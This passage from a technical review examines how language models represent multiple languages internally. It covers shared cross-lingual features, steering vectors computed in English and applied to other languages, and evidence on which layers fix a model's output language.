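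Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap between languages than a smaller model with 18 layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, puts Haiku's proportion of shared features at more than twice the smaller model's. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, which do not share an alphabet, and smaller for English and French. Better sharing between distant languages would be an important effect of scale, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Each model also has its own set of features, so part of the difference could come from the transcoders.

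Overlap alone does not show that the model uses the common features to produce its answers. The researchers examined this with attribution graphs for three more prompts, about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold, each in English, French and Chinese. For each prompt, they identified important features active in all three languages. These made up only 0.8 to 2.6 per cent of the features and other nodes in a graph, but 10 to 58 per cent of its paths passed through them.

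The shared features have far more influence than their number would suggest, but at the lower end of the range, 90 per cent of the paths bypass them. The gold prompt is a weak test of how a model turns a shared meaning into a particular language, because the answer is "Au" in all three languages. "Lima" is also the same in English and French. Only the eggplant prompt needs a different word in each language.

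### Changing the language in the last layers

Claude's training data are not public, so its graphs cannot show how the mixture of languages affects the circuit. Another research team trained its own small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese to study this. English made up 20 to 90 per cent of the training text, and one other model was trained without English. The team trained cross-layer transcoders on these models and also examined Llama 3.2 1B. Features in the middle layers responded to several languages in every mixture, including the one without English, although a very small model with four layers did not show this pattern.

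The team also found a few features in the final layers that are active on a large share of one language's tokens. In the model with 20 per cent English, a small number of these features were active on 50 to 100 per cent of their language's tokens. The team changed features that help produce output in a language, unlike Lindsey and colleagues, who had changed features that detect a language.

In one test, the team used French, English and German versions of a sentence that lists the seasons and breaks off after "are the four". They set the late features for the original language to zero, then added the features for another language at the activation values they had in the translated prompt.

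A feature that is active on most French tokens cannot identify one particular French word, so this intervention, unlike the late transplants that produced "libro", is unlikely to copy a finished answer. If the right French word becomes more likely, its meaning probably comes from the part of the state that the team did not change.

Words of the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but the team usually had to modify additional features or try a range of strengths to make the right word the top prediction. They still conclude that such interventions can reliably change the output language, but they give no success rate. The models they trained have at most 177 million parameters.

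For prompts such as *The opposite of "men" is "*, the team, like Lindsey and colleagues, found early features that indicate the output language after a quotation mark. These features were not consistently present in other kinds of prompt, so the language swap in Claude may depend partly on the quotation mark and might not work the same way on ordinary text.

The late features give some further support to the idea of a default language. Languages with a larger share of the training text had fewer features that were active on many tokens. The team suggests that English needs fewer of them because it is the default output. If so, the advantage comes from the amount of training text, and a model trained mainly on Chinese should default to Chinese. The team varied the share of English in the training mixtures but did not include a model with another dominant language, so their experiments did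 not test this prediction.

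## Changing non-English text with steering vectors computed in English

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features from an English prompt could change the first word of a French or Chinese answer. Steering vectors extend this test to longer text. If a model uses the same representations for all languages, a direction computed from English words should also steer its writing in Spanish or Chinese.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

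Wu and colleagues call such shared representations a semantic hub, after a neuroscience theory in which one region of the brain combines information from areas specialised for sight, hearing and other senses. They hypothesise that, in the middle layers, texts with the same meaning should have more similar hidden states than unrelated texts. If most of the training text was in one language, the hidden states for text in another language should also be closer to the next word in the main training language than to its translation in the language of the text. If the hypothesis is right, a steering vector computed in English should change Spanish or Chinese text about as well as one computed in the language of the text.

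### Steering with "Good" and "Bad"

To test this prediction, Wu and colleagues used the method that Turner and colleagues had applied to "Love" and "Hate". They subtracted the layer-17 state for "Bad" from the one for "Good", multiplied the difference by 5, and added the result to layer 17 at the beginning of the text. To make the text more negative, they subtracted the result instead. They compared this English vector with one from "Bueno" and "Malo" for Spanish text and one from 好 and 坏 for Chinese text.

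Llama 3 and Llama 2 then continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese text openings, with 10 random seeds. Each cell below gives average sentiment, disfluency and relevance, in that order. Sentiment is a classifier's score, where higher is more positive. Disfluency is how improbable the continuation is according to a larger Llama model, so lower is better. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the opening and the continuation.

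| Text | Push | Vector from | Llama 3 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | none | – | 0.143 / 7.35 / 0.861 | 0.144 / 8.58 / 0.850 |
| Spanish | negative | Spanish | 0.125 / 10.54 / 0.842 | 0.143 / 8.84 / 0.847 |
| Spanish | negative | English | 0.139 / 8.75 / 0.857 | 0.097 / 8.99 / 0.847 |
| Spanish | positive | Spanish | 0.175 / 7.98 / 0.856 | 0.164 / 9.11 / 0.844 |
| Spanish | positive | English | 0.159 / 7.35 / 0.859 | 0.149 / 8.35 / 0.849 |
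| Chinese | none | – | 0.178 / 11.06 / 0.869 | 0.223 / 14.63 / 0.844 |
| Chinese | negative | Chinese | 0.152 / 10.78 / 0.866 | 0.117 / 15.29 / 0.840 |
| Chinese | negative | English | 0.161 / 11.36 / 0.864 | 0.156 / 14.80 / 0.842 |
| Chinese | positive | Chinese | 0.153 / 11.12 / 0.870 | 0.359 / 545.94 / 0.839 |
| Chinese | positive | English | 0.179 / 10.90 / 0.869 | 0.227 / 14.14 / 0.845 |

All eight pushes with the English vector moved the average sentiment in the intended direction, which would be unlikely if the vector had no effect. Seven of the eight pushes with same-language vectors also did so. The exception was the positive Chinese push in Llama 3, which made the text slightly more negative.

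Wu and colleagues describe cross-language steering as consistently successful, which is true of the direction of the changes, but most of the changes are small. In Llama 3, the English vector changed average sentiment by at most 0.017, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.02 to 0.03. If the seeds are independent, none of these four changes is more than about 1.5 times its standard error. English and same-language vectors were similarly effective in Llama 3 partly because both had little effect. The clearest effect of an English vector was in Llama 2, where steering Spanish text toward negative sentiment lowered its score from 0.144 to 0.097. Steering toward positive sentiment in that model raised the score by only 0.004 and 0.005.

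The English vector also did little damage to fluency. But the largest shift in the table, from the positive Chinese push in Llama 2, came with an average disfluency of 546 (standard deviation 1,544), so the text must have broken down completely in at least one seed.

Wu and colleagues found a much stronger effect with sums. A model completing "4=1+" would normally write "3". The researchers added the difference between the states that precede the English words "two" and "three", and counted it as a success if the model wrote "2" and then "+1" to make the sum correct. At the best steering strength, this happened in more than 90 per cent of 846 sums. A vector computed in English can therefore change a specific number as well as a general tone. The "+1" is weaker evidence that the vector affected the model's calculation, because the model can read the "2" it has just written.

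### Why the output language stays the same

An English vector need not turn Spanish text into English, because the subtraction removes much of what the two English states have in common. In the additive formula with a remainder $r$ for whatever is specific to one concept in one language, the vector is

$$(z_{\text{GOOD}} + z_{\text{en}} + r_{\text{GOOD,en}}) - (z_{\text{BAD}} + z_{\text{en}} + r_{\text{BAD,en}}) = z_{\text{GOOD}} - z_{\text{BAD}} + (r_{\text{GOOD,en}} - r_{\text{BAD,en}})$$

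The English part $z_{\text{en}}$ cancels. Adding the state for "Good" alone would also add $z_{\text{en}}$ and might push the model towards English.

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) isolates the language instead, by taking the difference between a model's activations for English and for another language so that the shared content cancels. Adding these difference vectors improved accuracy on tasks with worked examples, across 19 languages and three models. The vectors also worked on other datasets and in related languages, which suggests that part of the language information is separable from the content.

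In the sentiment experiment, the prompt helped the subtraction keep the text in Spanish or Chinese. The openings were already in the target language, and Wu and colleagues added an instruction that all of the following text was in that language, because Llama models tended to switch back to English. Their table doesn't include the share of continuations in the right language. The relevance score may not reveal a switch to English, since it comes from a multilingual model that can match an English continuation to a Spanish opening.

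### A shared contrast is less than a shared concept

Even a perfect result would show only that English and Spanish share the direction from bad to good. They could still represent the rest of a word's meaning differently. Suppose the first of three numbers encodes approval, the second encodes "about taste" in English and the third encodes "about taste" in Spanish:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
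| DELICIOUS | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| DISGUSTING | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Difference | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |

Suppose a model encoded approval the same way in English and Spanish but encoded taste differently in each language. A steering vector for approval computed in English would then steer Spanish text perfectly, but transplanting the whole English state for DELICIOUS into a Spanish prompt would carry over the approval and lose the information about taste. The transplants by Dumas and colleagues, after which the model translated or defined the inserted word, are therefore better evidence for shared concepts than steering is. Steering adds evidence that a single direction can influence longer text.

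An intervention can also create similarity between languages that was not there before, so similar behaviour under an intervention doesn't prove that the languages already shared a space. Sundar, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *Steering into New Embedding Spaces*, fixed the neurons that best identified one language at their average values for that language, which usually made the model write in it. The final-layer states for all 22 languages moved to a new region instead of the one where that language's states normally lie. The average cosine distance between languages fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in an 8-billion-parameter Aya model, and the models became worse at predicting ordinary text. Some of the fall may be geometric, since adding the same vector to all states makes them point in more similar directions. But the models' states also became better for matching sentences to their translations,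 with up to twice the accuracy.

### When English vectors work better

Schut and colleagues found that English vectors generally worked best, even when the model was writing another language. If languages share one space, one might expect vectors from all of them to work equally well. The study tested Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B, Aya 23 35B and Mixtral 8x22B in English, French, German, Dutch and Chinese.

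The task was to make the model use a particular word when completing an open-ended sentence. For each of 72 target words, the dataset has, in every language, ten sentences that contain the word and ten openings that it could complete. For example, "They adopted a" could continue with "animal" or "daughter". To obtain a topic vector, the researchers took the average state for sentences with the target word and subtracted the average for a contrasting set of sentences. They also added a language vector to push the model towards the desired output language. A trial succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and the model did not stutter or become incoherent.

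The topic vectors had a weight of 5. Separate language vectors, with a weight of 10, helped set the output language. The success rates come from the best layers and are shown in a bar chart, with no figure given for the English advantage. Steering succeeded at between 20 and 40 per cent of layers, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer.

Shared spellings may have helped the English vectors in Dutch and French. Fourteen of the dataset's words, including "water", "film" and "taxi", are spelled the same in English and Dutch, and about as many match in French. An English vector that makes the letters "water" more likely would count as a success in Dutch even without a shared concept. Shared spellings can't explain an advantage in Chinese, where no words match.

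### Three explanations for the English advantage

Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose meaningful words in a space shaped by English. If so, English vectors would work best because they need no conversion.

Better estimates could produce the same result in a language-neutral space. Suppose the topic vector from language $\ell$ is

$$v_\ell = m + r_\ell$$

where $m$ is the direction common to all languages and $r_\ell$ is an unrelated remainder. Schut and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between topic vectors from different languages. If all remainders are equally long, each must be half as long as $m$, and every vector is about 27 degrees away from the common direction. If the English remainder were only a quarter as long as $m$, the English vector would be 14 degrees away and would work better in every language. Equal effectiveness therefore doesn't follow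 from a shared space, as Schut and colleagues assume.

The remainder may be smaller for English because the models were trained on more English text and split English words into fewer tokens. In Llama 3.1, for example, the target words average 1.39 tokens in English and 2.12 in German. The remainder might also be small because the common direction itself lies close to English, in which case this explanation differs very little from the English-shaped space.

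The vectors' lengths could matter too, because a longer vector changes the model's hidden states more at the same weight. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, suggest that models separate positive and negative words more sharply in English, which makes the English vectors longer. At the highest strength they tried, English vectors often made the output of Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B incoherent, while vectors pooled over 11 languages were generally more stable. Longer vectors would explain both English's advantage at moderate strength and its failure at high strength. But the pooled vectors also failed at the highest strength in Gemma 3 4B, where the scaled vector had a length of about 5,000, compared with about 2,000 for a typical hidden state on Javanese text.

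### A test with vectors of equal length

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, steered four models towards idiom, metaphor, irony or sarcasm in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. Each vector was the average state for figurative examples minus the average for literal image captions in the same language. They scaled every vector to the same length. The models then continued other captions, and another language model judged whether the result contained the intended figure of speech.

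Steering vectors computed in another language raised the average rate from 12.1 to 20.4 per cent across 408 combinations of model, languages and figure of speech. The rate rose by a statistically significant amount in 233 combinations and fell by a significant amount in 6. It rose most for metaphor and least for sarcasm.

English vectors had no general advantage. When the models wrote English, vectors from other languages did better on average than the English vector in three of the four models. In Qwen3-8B, they raised the rate from 10.2 to 26.0 per cent, while the English vector raised it to 21.9 per cent. If figurative style had its natural representation in English, English vectors should have done best at least in English text.

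Liu and colleagues also split each language's own vector into a part along the average of the other languages' vectors and a remainder orthogonal to it. The average worked as well as the language's own vector or better, and the remainder worked less well. This is expected under $m + r_\ell$ if most of the useful information is in $m$.

The vectors could also have picked up other differences between image captions and the figurative texts. But when Liu and colleagues replaced the captions with literal examples from the figurative datasets in two models, steering still worked on average. The larger difficulty is that these vectors steer toward a style rather than a topic. A metaphor can use many different words, while the test by Schut and colleagues requires one particular word, and English could still have an advantage in finding it.

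### Languages with little training text

Laurent and colleagues tested sentiment steering on a larger scale than Wu and colleagues. They computed vectors from lists of words with very positive or very negative ratings, either in English alone or in all 11 languages together. Three small models continued 1,000 neutral prompts per language, such as "He turned on the computer". A continuation counted as a success only if it had both the intended sentiment and the right language. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for the English vector and then for the pooled one:

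| Output language | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 / 94 | 45 / 45 | 66 / 66 |
| Chinese | 87 / 86 | 53 / 48 | 34 / 33 |
| Indonesian | 82 / 82 | 43 / 47 | 39 / 37 |
| Basque | 55 / 61 | 9 / 12 | 20 / 20 |
| Hausa | 55 / 59 | 2 / 2 | 9 / 10 |
| Javanese | 38 / 38 | 10 / 10 | 5 / 4 |
| Sundanese | 26 / 27 | 5 / 6 | 8 / 6 |

The amount of training text is a more likely reason for the failures than distance from English. In Gemma, the English vector worked nearly as well for Chinese as for English. Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese are related and all use Latin script here, but the success rate was 82 per cent for Indonesian and less than half that for the other two. The score may exaggerate this gap, because a Javanese prompt that the model continues in Indonesian counts as a failure even if the sentiment is right.

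The English vector is not clearly the cause either. The pooled vector was 4 to 6 percentage points better for Hausa and Basque in Gemma, but elsewhere the two were mostly close, and in Llama the English vector was slightly better for Javanese and Sundanese. Laurent and colleagues did not test vectors computed from Hausa or Javanese words alone, so we don't know whether vectors specific to these languages would work better. The pooled vector also depends on English, because the other ten word lists are automatic translations of the English one.

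They attribute Qwen's lower success with the pooled vector in Chinese to the model's specialisation in Chinese, which they say makes its Chinese representations resistant to influence from other languages. But the English vector worked better than the pooled one, so this result does not support a separate Chinese direction.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, a language could supply useful vectors even when text in that language did not respond to vectors from others. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate of figurative text in other languages by an average of 18.9 percentage points, but vectors from other languages changed the rate in Bengali text by −0.6 points. German vectors raised the rate in other languages by only 6.7 points, while vectors from other languages raised it in German text by 19.4 points. Roughly 4 of the 12 points between the Bengali and German vectors arise because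 the average for Bengali vectors leaves out Bengali text, which responds least.

Even the vector computed from Bengali text raised the rate of figurative language in Bengali only from 1.1 to 2.9 per cent. Direct instructions raised it to 20.8 per cent, so the model could produce figurative Bengali. In Ministral 3 8B, however, vectors from other languages raised the rate in Bengali text by 4.4 to 8.7 points. A failed transfer may therefore be better evidence of how a particular model generates a language than of whether that language shares a direction with English.

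### Do models think in English?

Researchers disagree about the role of English in models' internal representations, but they accept many of the same observations. Wendler et al. and Dumas et al. argue that concepts are language-neutral but lie closest to English words in models trained mostly on English. Wu et al. similarly argue that a model's dominant language acts as a scaffold for a shared space. Schut et al. go further and argue that models make key decisions in an English-centred space.

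Part of their evidence comes from reading hidden states with the logit lens while the models wrote 720 sentences. They counted how often an English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. For Chinese text, this happened for 71 per cent of words in Gemma, 69 per cent in Mixtral, 55 per cent in Llama and 41 per cent in Aya, the model with the broadest language coverage. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, words such as prepositions and articles seldom did. If a model composed whole sentences in English and then translated them, these words would presumably appear in English first too.

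Schut and colleagues also blended the states for "the capital of Canada" and its Dutch equivalent, "hoofdstad van Canada", in different proportions $\alpha$:

$$\alpha\,h(\text{Dutch}) + (1-\alpha)\,h(\text{English})$$

Accuracy for these blends was generally between the accuracies for the two languages. Like the successful averages over languages, this is consistent with a shared part for OTTAWA but does not rule out separate directions. The models tended to answer in English, which is evidence of a preference for English output, like the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but does not show that the fact itself is stored in English.

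Schut and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come partly from differences between the tasks. A translation prompt has one correct next word, while an open-ended sentence requires the model to choose what to write about. They also distinguish the concepts a model encodes from those it uses. A model could have several representations of a concept and use the English-like one only when it generates text freely.

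There are at least two claims here about the role of English. One is that the model turns its input into English words and translates them back. The English-donor control by Körner and colleagues is evidence against this for Chinese and Russian output in EuroLLM. The other is that shared states lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, and the evidence for this is good in models trained mostly on English. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with Chinese in Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese. When the model processed English text, the logit lens favoured Chinese in the middle layers. In BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced, no language clearly dominated.

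The present evidence best fits the view that representations are shared but lie closest to the main training language. Repeating the topic-steering experiment in Baichuan-2 would test this view further. If Chinese vectors worked best there, even for French or German text, the advantage would come from the training mixture rather than from anything particular to English.

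## Which layers commit a model to its output language

Steering can change what a model writes about while the text stays in Spanish or Chinese, so something in the model must keep the output language fixed. Studies of where this happens point to anywhere from the first few layers to the last two. Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, "commitment", for four different events:

| Event | What happens | How to detect it |
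|---|---|---|
| Registration | Some hidden state represents a cue to the output language, such as the label "Français" | Changing the representation of the cue changes the answer's language |
| Arrival | Information about the language reaches the last-token position | Transplanting the last-token state changes the answer's language |
| Lead | Words of the output language score higher than words of other languages | The logit lens |
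| Lock-in | It is too late to change the language | Interventions that worked at earlier layers fail |

A model's internal state can specify the output language many layers before words in that language become the most likely predictions. In Llama 2 7B, transplanting the last-token state at layer 12 was enough to make the model answer in Italian, but the logit lens showed the probability of Chinese words rising steeply only in the last five of the 32 layers. If Italian behaves the same way, the last-token state specifies the output language for about 15 layers before Italian words become the most likely.

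Lock-in is harder to define. A transplant after the last layer always carries over the donor's language, so strictly speaking a model is never locked in before it produces the word. A more useful definition is the layer after which changing the original cue no longer affects the answer. An experimenter could find this layer by replacing the states at "Français" from a chosen layer upwards, as Dumas and colleagues did at "citron", and checking at which starting layer the answer stops changing. None of the experiments compared below included this test.

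### Depths across the studies

Four studies add evidence on where a model's output language changes. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, and Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, tracked the output language through the layers with the logit lens. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, added a language direction at one layer after another. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained small models on five languages and swapped features in their final layers.

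Relative depth in the table is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. "Still open" means that an intervention at this depth changed the output language, so the model was not yet committed to one.

| Study | Model | Task | Method | Relative depth | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Naming an opposite | Sustained feature swap | First few layers | Registration |
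| Dumas and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Word into Italian | Transplant | 0.38 | Arrival |
| *Separating Syntax from Language* | Llama 3 8B | Phrase into Dutch | Transplant | 0.53 | Arrival |
| Fierro and colleagues | mT5 | Fact in English | Transplant | 0.63–0.79 | Arrival |
| *Language Defaults Before Content* | Three models | Sentence into English | Transplant | 0.41–0.56 | Arrival |
| *Language Defaults Before Content* | Three models | Sentence into Swedish or Russian | Transplant | 0.71–0.88 | Arrival or lead |
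| *Language Defaults Before Content* | Gemma 3 4B | Sentence into Russian | Logit lens | From 0.71 | Lead |
| Wendler and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Word into Chinese | Logit lens | About 0.85 | Lead |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Short questions | Logit lens | 0.78–0.94 | Lead |
| Tamo and colleagues | Qwen3 32B | Exam questions | Logit lens | 0.86 | Lead |
| Chou and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Continuing English text | Change to one feature | Mostly later layers | Still open |
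| Srivastav | Qwen3.5 2B | English to Chinese | Added direction | 0.71–0.96 | Still open |
| *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* | Small five-language models | Listing the seasons | Feature swap | Final layers | Still open |

For languages other than English, every logit-lens result is at a relative depth of 0.71 or more, whereas transplants can change the language from 0.38 onwards. A study that uses only the lens will therefore tend to place the choice of language in late layers.

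### Why Italian transfers early and Russian late

The transplant results also differ. Italian transferred at a depth of 0.38 in word translation, but Swedish and Russian transferred only at 0.71 to 0.88 in sentence translation. This may be because Italian is a well-resourced language in Latin script, the group for which Qian and Scherrer propose an early switch. If so, a Japanese donor would have transferred late in Llama 2 as well.

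The sentences with verbs and objects in *Separating Syntax from Language* provide a partial test of whether only English can transfer halfway through the model. The output languages were Chinese, English, Russian, Japanese and Turkish, and the donor's output language was English in one sixth of the 36 combinations. If only English could transfer, the average probability of an answer in the donor's language with the recipient's content could rise by at most 17 percentage points. In Aya Expanse 8B it rose by 27 points at layer 16 of 32, so at least one other language must have contributed. In Llama 3 8B it rose by 11 points, which English donors alone could explain.

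The experiments also measured different outputs. Dumas and colleagues measured the probability of the first token, while Qian and Scherrer examined the finished translation, which can stay in Ukrainian even if the patch makes a Russian first word more likely.

The layer at which a patch switches the output language also depends on how well the model writes the recipient's output language. Russian and Ukrainian donors switched the output from Kashmiri, which Gemma writes poorly, as early as layer 17. But a weak recipient language does not always lead to an early switch, since Chinese and Hindi donors still switched Khmer translations only at late layers.

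In logit lens readings of Gemma's translations into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic characters jumped to 38 per cent at layer 24 and reached 97 per cent at layer 33. Russian donors also began to work at layer 24, so these transplants may carry over a Russian word that is already forming rather than an instruction to write Russian. If so, the late onset is closer to the point where the output language takes the lead than to the point where language information arrives, and it does not contradict the early arrival of Italian.

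### Why early and late feature swaps both work

The early features that detect a language and the late features that help produce it could be the start and end of one pathway. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports that a linear function of early features and token embeddings predicts the activity of the late features, which would fit a model that passes language information from early to late layers. This result is only a correlation, but the swaps show that each set of features can affect the output.

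A late swap works because few layers remain that could restore the old language. What the model reads in later layers can undo an early swap, so the swap is more likely to last if the experimenter keeps applying it across layers, as Lindsey and colleagues did. In the hypothetical model with one language direction, the recipient's final value was −4, and a transplant at layer 5 raised it only to −2. Adding 1 at each of five layers would raise it to +1, making Italian 73 per cent likely.

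### Tuning only the last layers

Tamo and colleagues tested whether training a few layers is enough to control the output language. They gave Qwen3 32B and the multilingual model BLOOM 7.1B questions on general knowledge, mathematics and reading in up to six languages. The models were supposed to answer in the language of the question, even when the surrounding instructions were in English.

The researchers tracked language across layers by applying the logit lens at every position of the generated answer. They joined each layer's top tokens into words and ran a language identifier on them. In Qwen3 32B, English dominated until layer 55 of 64. Hidden states for translated prompts stayed very similar from layer 6 until about the same depth, then began to diverge. In BLOOM, English stayed below 10 per cent throughout. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese were prominent up to layer 10, weakened in the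 middle layers and recovered after layer 20.

The early peak in BLOOM may reflect the token the model has just read rather than a choice of output language. Early hidden states are still close to that token, which here was usually already in the target language. Qwen's curves include failed attempts to answer in the target language as well as successful ones, because many of its answers were in English. It answered fewer than 1 per cent of the French and Spanish general-knowledge questions in the right language, even when the instructions were in that language.

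The researchers then trained only the last two layers of Qwen and the last layer of BLOOM. They had 2,500 correctly answered business questions in five languages other than English, with reasoning in the language of each question, and used 80 per cent of them for training. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers in the right language, then the percentage of correct answers, for general-knowledge questions on other subjects with English instructions:

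| Layers trained | Qwen3 32B | BLOOM 7.1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / 61 | 29 / 22 |
| Last two (Qwen) or last one (BLOOM) | 100 / 74 | 99 / 21 |
| All | 100 / 79 | 100 / 34 |
| Random selection | 98 / 2 | 56 / 0 |

The result for Qwen is good evidence against the model committing to an output language early. Training left the first 62 layers unchanged, so their hidden states must have contained enough information to identify both the answer and the question's language. The untrained model often had this information but still wrote in English.

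The result of training only the last layers is weaker evidence that those layers normally choose the language, because training can give a layer a task it did not have before. The comparison with random layers does not settle this, because training those also brought Qwen to 98 per cent in the right language, although its answers became almost always wrong. Training all layers changed the same random layers without this loss of accuracy, so changing early or middle layers cannot by itself explain the loss. Training two neighbouring layers in the middle would be a more informative control.

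BLOOM may also have partly learned to avoid English, which is simpler than following the question's language. The training data contained no English questions, and after training its last layer, the share of English questions it answered in English fell from 99 to 88 per cent. With four trained layers and two passes through the data, it fell to 35 per cent. Qwen did not show this problem, answering at least 98 per cent of English questions in English in the mathematics and reading tests.

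Tamo and colleagues also present the unchanged similarity between languages in the middle layers as evidence that the training affected only language control. But those layers were frozen and receive no information from the last layers, so they must produce the same states as before for the same prompt.

### Strings that belong to two languages

An experiment by Martins and Dunn also counts against the idea that language matters only at the beginning and end of a model. They used 70 sentences that are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (this document will be published this week). They averaged the hidden states over all tokens of a sentence and checked whether the result was closest to the average for Portuguese, Spanish or French text. If the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B contained no language information, these ambiguous sentences and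 unambiguous ones should have looked alike there.

At layer 8 of 16, ambiguous sentences lay between the Portuguese and Spanish clusters, while versions preceded by a clearly Portuguese or Spanish sentence lay inside them. Another experiment included the preceding sentence in the input but measured only the ambiguous one. The preceding sentence still changed the representation of the ambiguous words, generally more in the middle layers than in the first and last ones. The language of the context thus affects how the model represents later words.

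Martins and Dunn also conclude that the model leans towards Spanish. Most ambiguous sentences were closest to the Spanish average in 10 of the 16 layers, but to the Portuguese one in layers 1 to 3 and layer 8. In the last two layers, most were closest to French, although none of them could be French. At least 97 per cent of the clear Portuguese examples were also closest to French in layers 14 to 16, as were all the clear Spanish examples in layer 15. The late layers therefore cannot be used to decide which language the model prefers. The averages came from parliamentary debates and the test sentences from news reports, so a difference in style may have distorted the comparison.

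A larger test avoids the problem by training a separate classifier for each layer to identify about 200 languages from 5,000 sentences each. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88, so language information is clearly present throughout this model. However, both tests concern the language of the text the model reads, not the language it is about to write. They show that the middle layers contain language information, but not that those layers commit the model to answering in a particular language.

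### Language neurons and forced answers

Gurgurov and colleagues looked for individual neurons that respond to particular languages in Llama 3.1 8B and three other models. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active on text in each of 21 languages and scaled these frequencies to add up to 1. With $q_\ell$ for the scaled frequency in language $\ell$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{\ell} q_\ell \log q_\ell$$

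A neuron that is active in only one language has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active in all 21 has the maximum, about 3.04. The researchers selected low-entropy neurons that were also active often enough in at least one language.

In Llama 3.1, most of these neurons were in layers 17 to 28, with a peak at layers 27 and 28. The logit lens showed words in the target language mainly at layers 25 to 30. Under the strictest selection, Chinese had 681 neurons and English only 61, another sign that English requires less dedicated machinery.

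To find where the models choose an output language, the study also measured a language identifier's uncertainty at each layer, meaning how evenly it spread its probability over possible languages. This uncertainty rose from about layer 20 in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, but fell towards the end in the more multilingual Aya models. Gurgurov and colleagues interpret both trends as evidence that the models choose a language in the final layers. A fall would be expected if a model settles on a language, but a rise fits better with a second language beginning to compete with English, so it does not show when the competition ends. The lens results also come from only six questions in each language.

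The interventions provide causal evidence. To force an answer into another language, the researchers set the neurons for the question's language to zero and added the average activity of the neurons for the desired language. Llama 3.1 then answered the German question "Wie geht es dir heute?" (how are you today?) with the Japanese for "I'm fine today". Across all language pairs, this method succeeded in 55 per cent of cases with the largest set of neurons. Adding the activity for the desired language without disabling the neurons for the original one succeeded in 43 per cent.

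The intervention shows that the model can answer a question in a different language without being instructed to. Its success does not identify which layer commits the model to that language, because these neurons are spread over many layers and the intervention applies at every token. The forced answers succeeded more often in well-resourced languages such as German and Chinese.

The researchers also disabled the neurons for one language after another while Llama 3.1 answered 70 English questions. When they disabled the English neurons, a few answers changed to Spanish, French or Russian. When they disabled the French neurons as well, the answers that changed were mostly in Russian. Some answers stayed in English, so the model does not rely only on these neurons to write English. The researchers had to set the neurons to −1 to get this effect, because setting them to zero was not enough.

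### No universal language layer

Srivastav searched for effective layers more systematically, in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, the study found a direction that separates sentences in one language from their translations in another. It then moved the model's hidden states along this direction by a multiple of the average distance between the two languages, usually at the last prompt token and every generated token.

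In Qwen3.5 2B, the effective depth for steering output away from English depended on the target language. Steering to Chinese worked best at layers 17 to 23 of 24, while steering to Spanish worked at layers 5 to 7 and again at layers 17 to 21. The effects were specific to the language direction used for steering. At layer 18, strong steering along this direction produced 99 per cent Chinese characters, compared with 3 per cent for a random change of the same size.

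*Multilingual Steering by Design* argues that the right depth for steering depends on how a model organises its languages, and that researchers can choose it in advance instead of trying every layer. Srivastav's results suggest that they would also have to consider the languages and the direction of the switch. In all eight comparisons, steering towards English worked over a wider range of layers and strengths than steering away from it. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, 83 per cent of attempts to steer towards English produced the right language without heavy repetition, compared with 7 per cent of attempts to steer from English to Chinese.

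Removing the language component gave different results from adding one. When Qwen3.5 2B wrote Chinese, removing the component in the early and middle layers hardly changed the output, but removing it at the final layer reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89 to 18 per cent. Later layers can presumably restore the component after an early removal, but no layers follow the final one. The removal also places the state halfway between the averages for the two languages, so the resulting shift to English suggests that the model defaults to English when its state favours neither language.

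Strong steering in late layers could still force a language, but often made the text unusable. Repetition and other signs of breakdown appeared in all 20 combinations of model and direction that the study tested at full depth, typically from a relative depth of about 0.75. Steering at that depth could still change the output language, but it damaged the rest of the answer more easily than in earlier layers. On 200 science questions, moderate steering moved Qwen's reasoning into Chinese in 98 per cent of cases and lowered accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent, mainly because some answers lacked a valid format. Strong steering produced Chinese in every case, but none of the answers were valid.

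### A sequence that runs again for every token

For a single next word, the results fit commitment in stages better than commitment at one layer. The model detects language cues in early layers, and in several tasks the last-token state can determine the output language by the middle layers. Words in that language usually become the top predictions only near the final layers. The gaps between these stages depend on the model, the language and competition from other cues. English is the main exception to the late timing, since transplanted activations and steering can switch the output to English across a wide range of layers.

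A whole answer requires many such runs, and the transplants into English show that the model's language choices in successive runs are connected, although it could in principle choose a different language each time. Qian and Scherrer intervened only while the model generated the first token, yet most of the finished translations were in English. If the model relied only on the label in the prompt, it should have returned to Chinese or Russian at the second token.

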